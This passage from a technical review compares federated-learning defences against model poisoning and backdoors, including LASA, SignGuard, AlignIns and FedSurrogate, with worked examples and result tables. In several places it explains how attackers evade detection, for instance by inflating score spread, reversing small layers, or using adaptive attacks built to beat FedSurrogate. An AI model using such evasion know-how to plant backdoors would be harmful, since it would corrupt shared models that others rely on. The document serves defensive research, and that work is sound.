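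Independent tests of either system are hard to find, so both sets of figures come mainly from the designers' own experiments. The two studies disagree about FLAME, which suggests that a ranking from one set of experiments may not hold in another. FLAME was the strongest competitor in the FLD study but caught fewer than half the backdoor attackers in the FLTracer study. In *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, FLAME was one of the two most consistent defences, although attacks still succeeded 34% of the time on average. *BackDFL* also found that several defences that failed against one backdoor on CIFAR-10 worked against it on traffic signs.

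### Sixty chances of a false alarm

FLD and FLTracer also differ in how they combine many scores into one decision, which matters at least as much as the scores themselves when edits are concentrated.

In an example model with 60 layers, the scores are scaled so that honest clients have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every layer. If an attacker scores 9 in one layer and looks ordinary in the other 59, the high score adds 9/60, or 0.15, to the attacker's average. If the layers are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√60, or 0.13, so averaging over layers again hides the edit by reducing it to a shift of barely more than one standard deviation.

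Taking the maximum keeps the 9 in view, but it gives an honest client 60 chances to be unlucky. If each layer has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

With ten honest clients in a round, the server would exclude four or five of them on average, without any attack.

The next table compares several rules, assuming that the attacker's edited layer always exceeds the threshold and that the other 59 layers behave like those of an honest client.

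| Rule for flagging a client | Honest clients flagged | Attacker with one extreme layer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over layers, threshold set for 1% false alarms | 1% | 8% |
| Any layer, 1% false alarms per layer | 45% | 100% |
| At least two layers | 12% | 45% |
| At least three layers | 2% | 12% |
| Any layer, 0.017% false alarms per layer | 1% | 100% |
| The same layer in two successive appearances | 0.6% | 0% the first time, 100% the second |

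If the layers' scores all rose and fell together, 60 tests would raise no more false alarms than one. FLTracer tests four features and flags a client if any of them is abnormal. With no attack and non-IID data, the four features separately flagged 1.8%, 3.3%, 3.0% and 1.7% of clients. Together they flagged 8.0%, compared with the 9.5% expected if they were independent. The features mostly flagged different clients, so the combined false alarm rate was close to the sum of the separate rates.

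### What the remedies cost

A stricter threshold looks best in the table because the edit there is very large. For normally distributed scores, reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.017% per layer raises the threshold from 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations. An edit whose score averages 3 standard deviations would then trigger its layer's alarm 22% of the time, down from 66%. The stricter threshold is also hard to set, because a false alarm should occur only once in about 6,000 tests and the server may have just ten clients from which to estimate the spread.

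*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) reports the same trade-off for a related outlier score. Malicious clients' models learn the backdoor to different degrees, so a threshold that avoids flagging honest clients misses some attackers. The paper proposes repeating the detection.

Voting lets the server use a per-layer threshold that would exclude too many honest clients if a single flag were enough. FLD needs this because its threshold of three MADs, without the 1.4826 factor, is only about two standard deviations for normal data and would flag 4% of honest clients per layer. If the 62 layers were independent, excluding clients for any one flag would remove about 93% of the honest ones. Requiring 31 flags makes the chance of such exclusions negligible, but it also lets through edits confined to a few layers, which layer-wise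 scoring was supposed to expose. Voting also doesn't protect an honest client whose unusual data shift many layers at once.

Waiting for evidence from several rounds removes accidental flags without hiding a concentrated edit. Zheng's *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* flags an update only if heat maps derived from it look suspicious over several rounds. This delays detection. An attacker who needs only one round will finish before the second flag, and a server that draws a tenth of its clients each round may wait ten rounds to see the same one again. Waiting also doesn't prevent false flags on a client with permanently unusual data, because it will look unusual every time.

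FLTracer's check against the client's history is meant to solve that last problem, but the evidence is mixed. Removing the check raised the false-positive rate from 6.8% to 14.7% against one stealthy backdoor, but lowered it from 2.3% to 0.8% against a simpler one.

Another option is to reduce the harm from false alarms. *FedDLAD* (Ding, 2025) readmits clients that the server seems to have flagged by mistake. *Defending the Edge* (2025) sets one of its thresholds at six MADs and scales flagged updates down to a tenth of their size, so a wrongly flagged client still contributes something. This scaling may be too lenient for a small layer. If an attacker moves the layer 100 times as far as an honest client would, the reduced update still moves it ten times as far.

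## LASA: the norm and signs of each layer

With LASA (Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation), the server rejects only the layers it flags, which reduces the harm from a false alarm. If an honest client has one odd layer, the server drops that layer for the round and still uses all the others. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (Xu, Zhang and Hu) proposed the method in a September 2024 preprint and was published in February 2025 at WACV, a computer-vision conference.

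### Filtering one layer at a time

LASA has four steps:

1. The server keeps the k entries of each client's update with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. By default it removes the smallest 30%.
2. For each layer, it computes the norm of what remains and a statistic of the signs.
3. It scores both numbers against those of the other clients and rejects a client's copy of the layer if either score is too extreme.
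4. It averages the remaining copies of each layer with equal weight and joins the averages into a full update.

The sign statistic is called positive direction purity:

ρ = ½ (1 + Σ sgn(x_j) / Σ |sgn(x_j)|)

where x_j are the layer's entries and sgn is 1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. If P entries are positive and N are negative, this simplifies to

ρ = P / (P + N)

which is the share of positive entries among those that survived the first step.

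The score is the difference from the median over clients, divided by the standard deviation. LASA compares the absolute value of the norm score with one threshold, λ_m, and that of the sign score with another, λ_d. An unusually small norm is therefore as suspect as an unusually large one. Because each score is scaled by the layer's own spread, the same two thresholds can serve a layer of ten biases and one with millions of weights. In most tests λ_d was 1. λ_m was 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2 on the other datasets.

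In the following example, clients 1 to 3 are honest. Client 4 sends four times client 1's update, and client 5 sends client 1's update with every sign reversed. The layer has four parameters, and the first step kept all of them.

| Client | Update in the layer | Norm | Norm score | Share positive | Sign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 2, −1) | 3.16 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 2, −2) | 3.61 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0 |
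| 3 | (1, 2, 1, −1) | 2.65 | −0.14 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | (8, 4, 8, −4) | 12.65 | 2.49 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | (−2, −1, −2, 1) | 3.16 | 0 | 0.25 | −2.50 |

With λ_m = 2 and λ_d = 1, the server rejects client 4 for its norm and client 5 for its signs. Either test alone would have missed one of them. Multiplying a layer by a positive number changes its norm but not its signs, and negating the layer changes ρ to 1 − ρ but keeps the norm the same.

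### What the share of positive entries misses

Client 5 stands out only because honest clients raised more parameters than they lowered. If they had raised two and lowered two, as in (2, −1, 2, −1), the reversed layer would be (−2, 1, −2, 1), which also has two positive entries. Both layers would score 0.5 and have the same norm, so LASA couldn't distinguish them.

The statistic counts the signs but doesn't record which parameter each one belongs to. In a final layer with ten class biases, an update that raises only "bird" has ρ = 0.1, and so does one that raises only "car". To tell them apart, the server needs to compare each sign with a reference for the same parameter, as sign agreement does. If most clients move the four parameters in the directions (+, −, +, −), the honest layer matches all four signs and the reversed layer matches none.

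In real networks, positive and negative entries are often nearly balanced, so the signs of a layer filled with random noise may look normal. Xu and colleagues note that such noise leaves the expected sign statistic unchanged, so LASA depends on the norm to detect it.

### What sparsification does to a small layer

The first step ranks entries over the entire update, so one cutoff applies to every layer. The share of entries a layer loses depends on their size, so a layer with few parameters loses no larger a share than the others if its entries are as large as theirs. In the earlier example, the layers had 1,000,000 and 100 parameters and a typical entry was 0.01 in both, so each layer would lose about 30% of its entries.

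If the small layer's entries are instead typically 0.001, and the entries in both layers follow normal distributions centred on zero, the cutoff is about 0.004, or nearly four standard deviations for the small layer. An honest client would lose all 100 of its entries in that layer about 99% of the time. If a malicious client enlarged its entries tenfold, they would survive, and its norm would stand out because most other clients' norms would be zero. However, the layer would also stop learning, because honest clients' changes to it would almost never reach the average. The sign statistic would be zero divided by zero for most clients, so the software would need a rule for that case.

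Removing even some of a layer's values makes its signs less informative. If two of ten biases remain, ρ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Keeping the largest 70% of values within each layer would avoid the problem, but the LASA paper does not test that version.

The LASA experiments varied the share of entries removed from 10% to 99%. Under ByzMean, an attack that steers the average to a malicious target, accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) stayed between 97.5% and 98.1% throughout. At 99%, accuracy on Shakespeare, a next-character prediction task, was 60.5%, compared with 66.0% at the default 30%. These results are for the whole model and don't show how many entries were removed from each layer.

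### Why the thresholds have to be low

A threshold of one standard deviation is strict. If honest values follow a normal distribution and nobody is attacking, each test rejects 32% of honest clients. With both thresholds at 1 and independent scores, the server would discard more than half of the honest copies of every layer. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Without an attack, LASA reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.7% for plain averaging.

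The threshold has to be low because attackers inflate the standard deviation that the server uses to score them. Suppose a quarter of the clients send a layer whose norm is five honest standard deviations above the honest average. The measured standard deviation rises to 2.3 times the honest one, and the attackers score only 1.96. With a threshold of 1, the server catches them and rejects about 3% of honest clients, but with a threshold of 2 it misses them.

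Larger changes don't help the server much beyond that point. If a share p of the clients all send the same very extreme value, their score approaches

1 / √(p(1 − p))

which is 2.3 when p is a quarter. A threshold of 3 would never flag them, no matter how extreme the value. Measuring spread with the MAD would avoid this limit as long as attackers are a minority, though the MAD of the sign shares in the example above is zero.

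Xu and colleagues report how accuracy under ByzMean changed with the sign threshold when the norm threshold was 2 and 25% of clients were malicious. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, divided by writer.

| Sign threshold λ_d | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.9% | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 98.0% | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | 97.5% | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| 3.0 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 28.3% |

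The collapse at 3 matches the formula's prediction, though ByzMean's malicious clients don't all send the same update and their number varies from round to round. The norm threshold shows a similar pattern under random noise, where raising it from 2 to 4 reduced accuracy on FEMNIST from 84.0% to 69.4%.

### The robustness proof

LASA comes with a proof that the global update stays close to the honest average. Xu and colleagues call a rule κ-robust if the expected squared distance between the two is at most κ. They assume that the loss is smooth, that honest gradients are unbiased with average variance ν̄, and that clients' gradients differ from their common average by a limited amount ζ̄. Sparsification keeps at most a share c_k of an update's squared length and removes at most a share b_k. The proof also needs at least n/2 − f clients to pass the filter in every layer, where f of the n clients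 are malicious. It then gives

κ = 2c_k (1 + f / (n − 2f)) (2ν̄ + ζ̄ + 2C_m² + 2C²) + b_k C²

where C bounds the norm of honest updates and C_m bounds the norm of malicious ones.

This guarantee is too weak to be useful, because it can't show that LASA does better than a server that ignores every client and leaves the model unchanged. The squared lengths kept and removed add up to the whole, so c_k + b_k is at least 1. The formula for κ contains at least 4c_k C² + b_k C², so κ is never below C². The server that ignores every client is already within a squared distance of C² from the honest average, because no honest update is longer than C.

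The formula also has no term for the sign threshold, so the bound doesn't reflect the benefit of the sign filter, which matters most against subtle attacks. When honest clients agree, the bound for adapted Krum in *Fixing by Mixing* shrinks to zero, but LASA's stays at C² or higher. This makes the LASA paper's comparison with Krum's rate hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two definitions of κ differ.

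### SignGuard and the signs of the whole model

The main competing defence in LASA's tests is SignGuard, an earlier method that applies norm and sign checks to the entire update. Xu, Huang and colleagues designed it in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021), after studying an attack called Little is Enough, which shifts every parameter slightly. They prove that such an update can be closer to the honest average than some honest updates are, and have a higher cosine with it. Distance and direction checks can therefore rank the malicious update above honest ones. However, the shift is visible in the signs. A parameter's average change is often small compared with the differences between clients, so a modest negative shift turns many positive entries negative.

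SignGuard first rejects updates whose norm is less than 0.1 times or more than 3 times the median norm. It then picks a random 10% of the parameters and computes the shares of positive, negative and zero entries in each client's update. A clustering algorithm groups clients with similar shares, and the server trusts the largest group. The server clips the updates that pass both checks to the median norm and averages them.

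SignGuard's designers tested it with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and IID data. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reached 92.9% accuracy under the Little is Enough attack, compared with 55.9% for plain averaging and 42.6% for MultiKrum. It rejected every malicious update and accepted 95% of the honest ones.

Reversed updates were much harder to detect. Xu, Huang and colleagues found that positive and negative entries are about equally common in ResNet-18, so SignGuard accepted 39% of the reversed updates and only 69% of the honest ones. Adding a cosine feature reduced the share of reversed updates accepted to 10% and raised accuracy from 88.6% to 92.5%. Under the other attacks, however, it lowered the share of honest updates accepted from 95% to 97% down to 77% to 79%.

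Small layers barely affect these shares. In the digit network of McMahan and colleagues, a random tenth of the parameters has about 166,000 entries, and on average only one of them is one of the ten output biases.

### LASA in experiments

The LASA paper compared LASA with SignGuard and other defences under eight attacks, with a quarter of all clients malicious. The server drew 25 clients per round for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 100 clients per round for the other datasets. FEMNIST and Shakespeare were non-IID, and the other datasets were IID. Each table cell gives the average accuracy over the eight attacks, followed by the accuracy when malicious clients reverse their updates.

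| Dataset | Plain averaging | SignGuard | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56.9% / 96.9% | 97.5% / 96.9% | 97.8% / 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 52.1% / 83.9% | 87.4% / 87.1% | 87.7% / 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.1% / 82.1% | 85.7% / 80.0% | 88.6% / 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.2% / 48.1% | 61.2% / 47.6% | 63.6% / 62.9% |
| FEMNIST | 50.1% / 81.3% | 82.9% / 79.4% | 83.7% / 81.7% |
| Shakespeare | 50.2% / 60.4% | 63.5% / 59.8% | 65.2% / 62.6% |

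The averages here are calculated from the individual results because several of the published averages don't match those results. For SignGuard on Shakespeare, Xu and colleagues report an average of 62.0%, but the eight results average 63.5%, which roughly halves LASA's lead there.

LASA had the higher average on every dataset. Reversal was still its worst attack on all six, and on FEMNIST it did barely better than plain averaging. This is expected, because a sign statistic can't detect a reversal when the signs are balanced. Filtering each layer separately probably helps, since some layers have more positive than negative entries even when the whole model is balanced, and LASA can at least remove those layers.

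Most of LASA's lead over SignGuard on CIFAR-10 comes from three crude attacks: reversed updates, random updates and honest updates with added noise. Under each of the other five attacks, the gap was less than one point. The results for the two noise attacks are puzzling, because noise of the strength used has a norm above 1,600 across ResNet-18's 11 million parameters, and SignGuard's norm limit ought to remove it easily. These two attacks lowered SignGuard's accuracy by at most half a point in its own tests, but by about seven or eight points in LASA's. The set-ups differ, so it is hard to say how much of the lead comes from working layer by layer.

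LASA's advantage was larger when clients' data differed more. Under the ByzMean attack on CIFAR-10, LASA reached 56.0% and SignGuard 51.9% with strongly non-IID data (α = 0.1), compared with 84.3% and 83.3% at α = 1.0.

These accuracies are the best reached at any point in a run, averaged over three runs, so a model that collapsed late in training would still score well. All eight attacks were untargeted and altered the whole update, so backdoors and edits to a single layer remain untested.

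### Which parts of LASA do the work

The next table shows how accuracy changed when Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method. Each cell gives accuracy under the Min-Max attack, followed by accuracy under added noise. Min-Max keeps its malicious updates within the distances that separate honest updates from each other.

| Parts used | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 76.3% / 47.7% | 58.8% / 48.2% |
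| Sparsification only | 75.0% / 86.0% | 44.4% / 54.9% |
| Norm filter only | 85.7% / 89.4% | 40.5% / 84.3% |
| Sign filter only | 89.2% / 83.1% | 84.3% / 68.4% |
| Norm and sign filters | 88.4% / 88.5% | 84.2% / 84.0% |
| All three | 88.6% / 88.8% | 84.2% / 84.1% |

The two filters complement each other as intended. On FEMNIST, the norm filter handled the noise attack but did worse under Min-Max than no defence, perhaps because it removed honest clients and kept malicious ones. The sign filter did well under Min-Max but poorly against noise. With both filters in place, sparsification added only 0.13 points on average across these two attacks and one other. The main argument for it is theoretical, and the bound is uninformative. Given its possible effect on a layer with small changes, an operator worried about concentrated edits could reasonably leave it out.

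The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of working layer by layer, because none of the variants applied the same two filters to the whole update. The FLD study made that comparison for its own score. For LASA, the only reason to expect a benefit against concentrated edits is the earlier argument about dilution.

Xu and colleagues also compared detection rates on Shakespeare under ByzMean. Both defences caught most malicious updates, but SignGuard wrongly rejected about 15% of honest ones, while LASA rejected very few. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they counted a client when LASA accepted some of its layers and rejected others.

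### AlignIns and a reference for the signs

The same three researchers proposed AlignIns at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2025. It solves the problem of opposite updates with equal sign counts, but it scores the whole model instead of each layer. AlignIns targets backdoors, while LASA's tests covered only attacks on general accuracy.

The first of its two measures is the cosine between a client's update and the current global model. A positive value means the update tends to enlarge the existing weights, and a negative value means it tends to shrink them. The second measure is sign agreement with the majority of clients, counted only over the k largest entries of the client's update.

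The server scores both measures using the median and standard deviation, as LASA does, and removes clients that are extreme in either direction, including those that agree with the majority unusually often. It then clips the remaining updates and averages them.

Xu and colleagues criticize earlier defences for overlooking differences in overall direction and in the directions of individual parameters. They report that AlignIns resisted backdoors better than existing defences on both IID and non-IID data. In their ablation on non-IID data, however, most of the improvement appeared only after they added clipping, so the two direction measures alone do not explain most of it.

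Reversing a small layer would hardly affect either measure. In the two-layer example, the small layer has 100 of about a million parameters. If k is 300,000, reversing all 100 changes the sign agreement by at most 0.03 percentage points, and the cosine with the global model changes by a similarly small amount unless that layer's weights are very large.

The obvious combination is to compute agreement with the majority signs inside each layer. How well this would work depends on the number of parameters in the layer and on how much honest clients agree. Suppose an honest client matches the majority on 70% of a layer's entries, so a layer with its signs reversed matches on 30%. If the entries vary independently, the difference is 8.7 standard deviations in a layer of 100 parameters, but only 2.8 in a layer of ten. If clients have very different data, honest agreement might fall to 55%. The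 reversed layer would then match on 45%, and the difference would be 2.0 standard deviations with 100 parameters and 0.6 with ten.

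## FedSurrogate: layers where clients disagree in direction

LASA scores every layer the same way. FedSurrogate (Abacha et al., May 2026) first selects a few layers, then looks for attackers only in those. It selects layers where clients' updates point in different directions, on the theory that a backdoor makes malicious updates diverge from honest ones in the layers that carry it. It also repairs flagged updates instead of discarding them.

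### Scoring the layers

For each layer l, the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients and takes the average:

d_l = average of 1 − cos(u_i,l, u_j,l) over all pairs of clients i and j

It then divides d_l by the median over layers, so a layer with typical disagreement scores 1. The table shows this calculation for three clients and two layers. Updates in the small layer are a hundredth as long as those in the large one.

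| | Large layer | Small layer |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1's update | (4, 3) | (0.04, 0.03) |
| Client 2's update | (3, 4) | (0.03, 0.04) |
| Client 3's update | (5, 0) | (−0.04, 0.03) |
| Distance between clients 1 and 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Distance between clients 1 and 3 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Distance between clients 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Average distance | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Divided by the median (0.49) | 0.43 | 1.57 |

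The small layer gets the higher score because cosine distance ignores length. This avoids the dilution that affects whole-model norms, but it also lets a client multiply its update in a layer by ten without changing the layer's score. FedSurrogate doesn't clip updates later.

The server joins each client's updates in the selected layers into one vector and computes the cosine distances between these vectors. It then groups the clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups of points and leaves isolated points ungrouped. FLAME also uses HDBSCAN, but on whole updates. The server trusts the largest group if it has more than half of the clients (at least 11 out of 20). The rest are suspects.

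Joining the layers partly restores the dilution. If the server selected both layers in the example, clients 1 and 3 would be 0.20 apart, the same as in the large layer alone. A small layer can therefore have the highest score and still hardly affect the clustering.

### Five layers in every round

Abacha and colleagues define a threshold for selecting layers, based on the median and MAD of the scores, but in all their experiments the server takes the five highest-scoring layers instead. With the threshold, the server might select no layers in a round without malicious clients, whereas with the top-five rule it still selects five and looks for outliers where honest clients disagree most.

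It is unclear whether the rule excludes any layers on the two simpler datasets. The network used there has only four layers, so taking five would include the entire model. If the software counts weights and biases separately, there are eight blocks and the rule leaves out three.

Honest clients can disagree strongly in direction. In the earlier three-class example, suppose one honest client has only cars, another only birds and a third only dogs. With an untrained model, their first steps push the three output biases in these proportions:

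- cars only: (+2, −1, −1)
- birds only: (−1, +2, −1)
- dogs only: (−1, −1, +2)

Every pair has a cosine of −0.5, so the average distance is 1.5. This is the highest average three clients can have, because three directions can't all be opposite to one another, so an attack could not give this layer a higher score than these honest clients do.

For n clients, the maximum average distance is n / (n − 1), or about 1.05 for 20 clients. If the median layer has an average distance of 0.3, another layer can score up to 3.5. If honest clients disagree so much that the median is 0.8, the highest possible score is only 1.3, which makes an attack much harder to distinguish.

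An attacked layer is also less likely to be selected when there are fewer attackers. Among 20 clients there are 190 pairs, and with four attackers, 64 of them pair an attacker with an honest client. Suppose all distances in a layer are 0.5, except that attackers are at a distance of 1 from honest clients. Four attackers would then raise the layer's average from 0.50 to 0.67, but a single attacker would raise it only to 0.55. The lone attacker's layer would be left out if disagreement among honest clients pushed the averages of five other layers above 0.55.

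### The second score

Abacha and colleagues acknowledge that clustering alone flags many honest clients when their data differ. The server therefore gives every client a second score and uses it to correct both groups. This score uses a fixed set of layers, regardless of which ones the server selected for clustering. The set consists of the two fully connected layers in the small network, and some of the middle layers and the classifier in ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 set excludes the last group of convolutional layers, which holds about three quarters of the parameters.

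Let g_i be client i's update in the fixed layers and g* the average of these updates over all clients, weighted by their number of training examples. The score compares the client's distance from the average model with the average update. Since all clients started from the same global model, it simplifies to

score_i = cos(g_i − g*, g*)

The server rescales the scores in each round to run from 0 to 1 and then averages each client's scores over all rounds so far.

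The paper contradicts itself about what the score means. The text describes clients with high scores as honest and those with low scores as attackers. But under the paper's rules, the server moves trusted clients with unusually high scores to the suspect group and moves suspects with low scores to the trusted group. The cutoff for a low score is 0.4 or the suspects' median score, whichever is lower.

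The formula fits the rules better than the text does. Suppose the average update is (1, 0). A client that sends (0.8, 0.3) moves in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.94, but its score before rescaling is −0.55 because it doesn't move as far as the average. A client that sends (2, 0.3) scores 0.96. The score therefore tends to be high for clients with long updates. In the experiments, malicious clients trained for five epochs per round and honest clients for two, so the attackers probably had longer updates and higher scores.

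If this explanation is right, the second score is partly a check on length. It might miss attackers who train no longer than other clients, and it could flag honest clients with a lot of data, since they take more training steps per epoch.

A test on CIFAR-10 also supports the rules. When Abacha and colleagues raised the cap on the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.4, the false-positive rate fell from 24.7% to 3.7%, as expected if the server rescues low scorers. The software could still reverse the score before applying the rules, in which case the text would be right and the formula incomplete. Readers can't tell from the paper whether it does, but they should be able to tell from the public code.

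FedDLAD has a simpler way to rescue honest clients. The server averages the trusted clients' updates and readmits the suspects whose updates have the highest cosine similarity to this average, as long as that similarity is positive. Its reference uses only trusted clients, whereas FedSurrogate's average includes the suspects. Abacha and colleagues argue that using all clients prevents coordinated attackers from biasing the reference, but it seems more likely to help them. Weighting by the number of examples, which FLAME avoids for security reasons, makes this worse.

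### Limits of the rescue

Because the cutoff never exceeds the suspects' median score, the server can rescue only about half of the suspects in a round. If clustering marks eight honest clients as suspects in a round without attackers, and their scores all differ, the server will treat at least four of them as malicious. Abacha and colleagues list normal behaviour in attack-free rounds as a design goal, but they report no run of FedSurrogate without attackers.

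Averaging scores over rounds protects honest clients from a single bad round, but it also delays the response to a client that turns malicious later. If a client scores 0.2 for 40 rounds and then 0.9 in every round after that, its average takes another 17 rounds to rise above 0.4, and the server could still rescue it until then.

An edit outside the fixed layers doesn't affect the second score. The server could correctly flag a client as suspect for an unusual early layer, then clear it because its later layers look normal. Final-layer detectors have the same weakness, and here it reduces the benefit of choosing layers afresh in each round.

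### Repairing an update

When the server confirms that a client is malicious, it replaces the client's selected layers with those of the most similar trusted or rescued client, the donor, and leaves the other layers unchanged. It measures similarity by the cosine distances from the clustering step. In the final average, trusted clients have a weight of 1, rescued clients 0.7 and repaired clients 0.3.

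If an honest client is wrongly flagged, replacing layers discards less of its update than excluding it would, since most of its layers still contribute. But the substitute layers add no new information, because the server is only counting the donor's layers 1.3 times.

The server repairs only the layers it selected and doesn't limit the length of the update in the others. With 16 trusted clients and four repaired ones, each repaired update makes up 1.7% of the average, compared with 5% if all clients had equal weight. If an attacker the server had caught moved an unselected layer 100 times as far as an honest client would, the average for that layer would still shift by 1.7 times a normal update.

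Choosing the most similar donor can also increase an attacker's influence when the server fails to flag it. Suppose the server flags three of four attackers and trusts the fourth. Attackers who share a backdoor tend to have similar updates, so the fourth may become the donor for the other three. Its selected layers would then make up 10.6% of the average, compared with 5.9% if the server had excluded the three it flagged.

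### Detection and accuracy

Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used 20 clients, all of which took part in each of the 100 rounds. Four of the clients were malicious and poisoned 30% of their data.

FedSurrogate divided the data among clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. In the usual version of this method, the software draws 20 random shares for each class, one per client, which add up to one, and divides the class's images accordingly. With a very large parameter, every client would get about 5% of each class. With 0.5, about a quarter of the shares are below 0.5%, which on CIFAR-10 is fewer than 25 of a class's 5,000 training images.

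The tests covered three backdoor attacks. In the centralized attack, every malicious client uses the full trigger, while in DBA each one uses part of it. Neurotoxin changes parameters that honest clients rarely update, so later training is less likely to erase the backdoor.

The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over the three attacks. The detection columns give the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate, and the other columns give main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate. The table includes two defences not discussed earlier. FLShield tests updates on data held by trusted participants, and SPMC weights each client by how well it agrees with groups of other clients.

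| Defence | CIFAR-10, detection | CIFAR-10, accuracy and attack | CIFAR-100, detection | CIFAR-100, accuracy and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | 90.0% / 81.9% | – | 69.7% / 76.6% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.4% / 7.5% | 87.7% / 1.8% | 99.3% / 5.4% | 66.7% / 0.2% |
| FLAME | 99.9% / 31.9% | 83.3% / 1.8% | 100% / 31.9% | 56.7% / 0.3% |
| AlignIns | 33.0% / 41.5% | 87.6% / 60.7% | 98.6% / 14.9% | 65.4% / 0.2% |
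| FoolsGold | 73.1% / 38.2% | 86.3% / 25.9% | 86.9% / 11.1% | 66.4% / 3.6% |
| FedGrad | 67.0% / 74.6% | 81.7% / 33.9% | 67.0% / 62.4% | 55.0% / 33.5% |
| Snowball | 100% / 87.6% | 54.9% / 5.1% | 100% / 87.6% | 44.9% / 0.4% |
| FLShield | 12.3% / 7.1% | 89.9% / 76.0% | 29.3% / 2.9% | 69.7% / 73.1% |
| SPMC | 1.0% / 7.2% | 89.7% / 79.4% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 69.9% / 72.6% |

Across the four datasets, FedSurrogate's false-positive rate ranged from 1.1% to 9.1%, and attack success stayed below 2.1%. FLAME stopped the attacks about as well but wrongly flagged about 32% of honest clients, or five of the 16. That left it with 11 clients, a bare majority, which helps explain its lower accuracy. Snowball kept only about two honest clients per round. The team ran Snowball without its warm-up stage to fit into 100 rounds, so the result may understate the full method's performance.

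Other defences had lower false-positive rates than FedSurrogate in some tests, although Abacha and colleagues claim it had the lowest in every test. Some of these defences flagged almost no clients at all. FoolsGold, however, was clearly better against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, where it caught 99.8% of attackers and flagged 1.0% of honest clients, compared with 98.8% and 7.9% for FedSurrogate.

Under the same attacks, FedSurrogate's average accuracy was lower than that of plain averaging by 0.1 points on MNIST, 1.3 on Fashion-MNIST, 2.4 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. This comparison may exaggerate the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 90.3% under the centralized attack but only 89.2% without any attack, perhaps because the malicious clients' extra training on their clean images improved the main task. FedSurrogate's 87.9% is 1.3 points below the attack-free figure.

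### Why the other defences vary so much

AlignIns caught a third of the attackers on CIFAR-10 but nearly all on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it flagged honest clients more often than malicious ones, so the attackers' direction scores must often have been closer to the median than honest clients' scores were. Abacha and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that honest updates vary more when there are 100 classes, which makes a tight group of attackers easier to isolate.

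In their own CIFAR-10 experiments with AlignIns, Xu and colleagues also used 20 clients, 20% of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. They reported an attack success rate of 1.7% for a backdoor with a fixed trigger, while Abacha and colleagues measured 87.8% for their centralized attack. The two set-ups differ in the network, the number of rounds and the share of poisoned data, among other things. AlignIns may also be sensitive to small changes, because Xu and colleagues measured 47% attack success without its clipping step.

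FedGrad's averages don't show that it almost entirely failed to detect Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which left attack success above 99.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, however, it caught every attacker using the same attack.

Most of these differences are much smaller with IID data. On the IID version of CIFAR-10, average attack success was 0.3% for AlignIns, 0.4% for FedSurrogate, 0.5% for FoolsGold and 0.7% for FLAME. The first three also had nearly the same accuracy, at about 91%. FedSurrogate's advantage is therefore mainly on non-IID data, where a server is most likely to need it.

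### More attackers and concentrated attacks

FedSurrogate assumes an honest majority, but on CIFAR-10 it failed before attackers reached half. Attack success stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. The minimum size of the trusted group probably contributes. At 45%, only 11 of the 20 clients are honest, so all of them must end up in one group for the server to find an honest majority. At 20%, up to five honest clients can fall outside the group. With the attackers' share fixed at 20%, attack success stayed between 1.4% and 2.5% for populations of 20 to 100 clients.

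Abacha and colleagues also tested three attacks that more closely resemble the concentrated edits layer-wise detection should catch. LP, from earlier work, poisons only the layers that matter most for the backdoor. They designed the other two, CSA and CLA, with knowledge of FedSurrogate. CSA keeps the update in every layer close to an honest direction, and CLA also confines the backdoor to a few layers.

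| Attack | CIFAR-10, detection | CIFAR-10, accuracy and attack | CIFAR-100, detection | CIFAR-100, accuracy and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 95.5% / 16.4% | 84.7% / 1.1% | 99.8% / 1.8% | 63.8% / 0.2% |
| CSA | 99.8% / 9.9% | 87.5% / 1.3% | 100% / 2.8% | 66.8% / 0.3% |
| CLA | 99.8% / 3.1% | 87.6% / 2.5% | 100% / 1.2% | 66.5% / 0.2% |

These results are encouraging, and few of the defences discussed so far have been tested against attacks of this kind. But there are no results for plain averaging under the same attacks, so we can't tell how dangerous the attacks were. On CIFAR-10, LP also raised the false-positive rate to 16.4%, or between two and three honest clients per round, which is above the 10% limit claimed in the paper's abstract for all attack types.

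Abacha and colleagues credit the scores accumulated over many rounds for catching CSA and CLA, which both imitate honest directions. Those scores also depend on the length of an update. Training malicious and honest clients for the same number of epochs would show how much of the detection depends on a difference in epochs.

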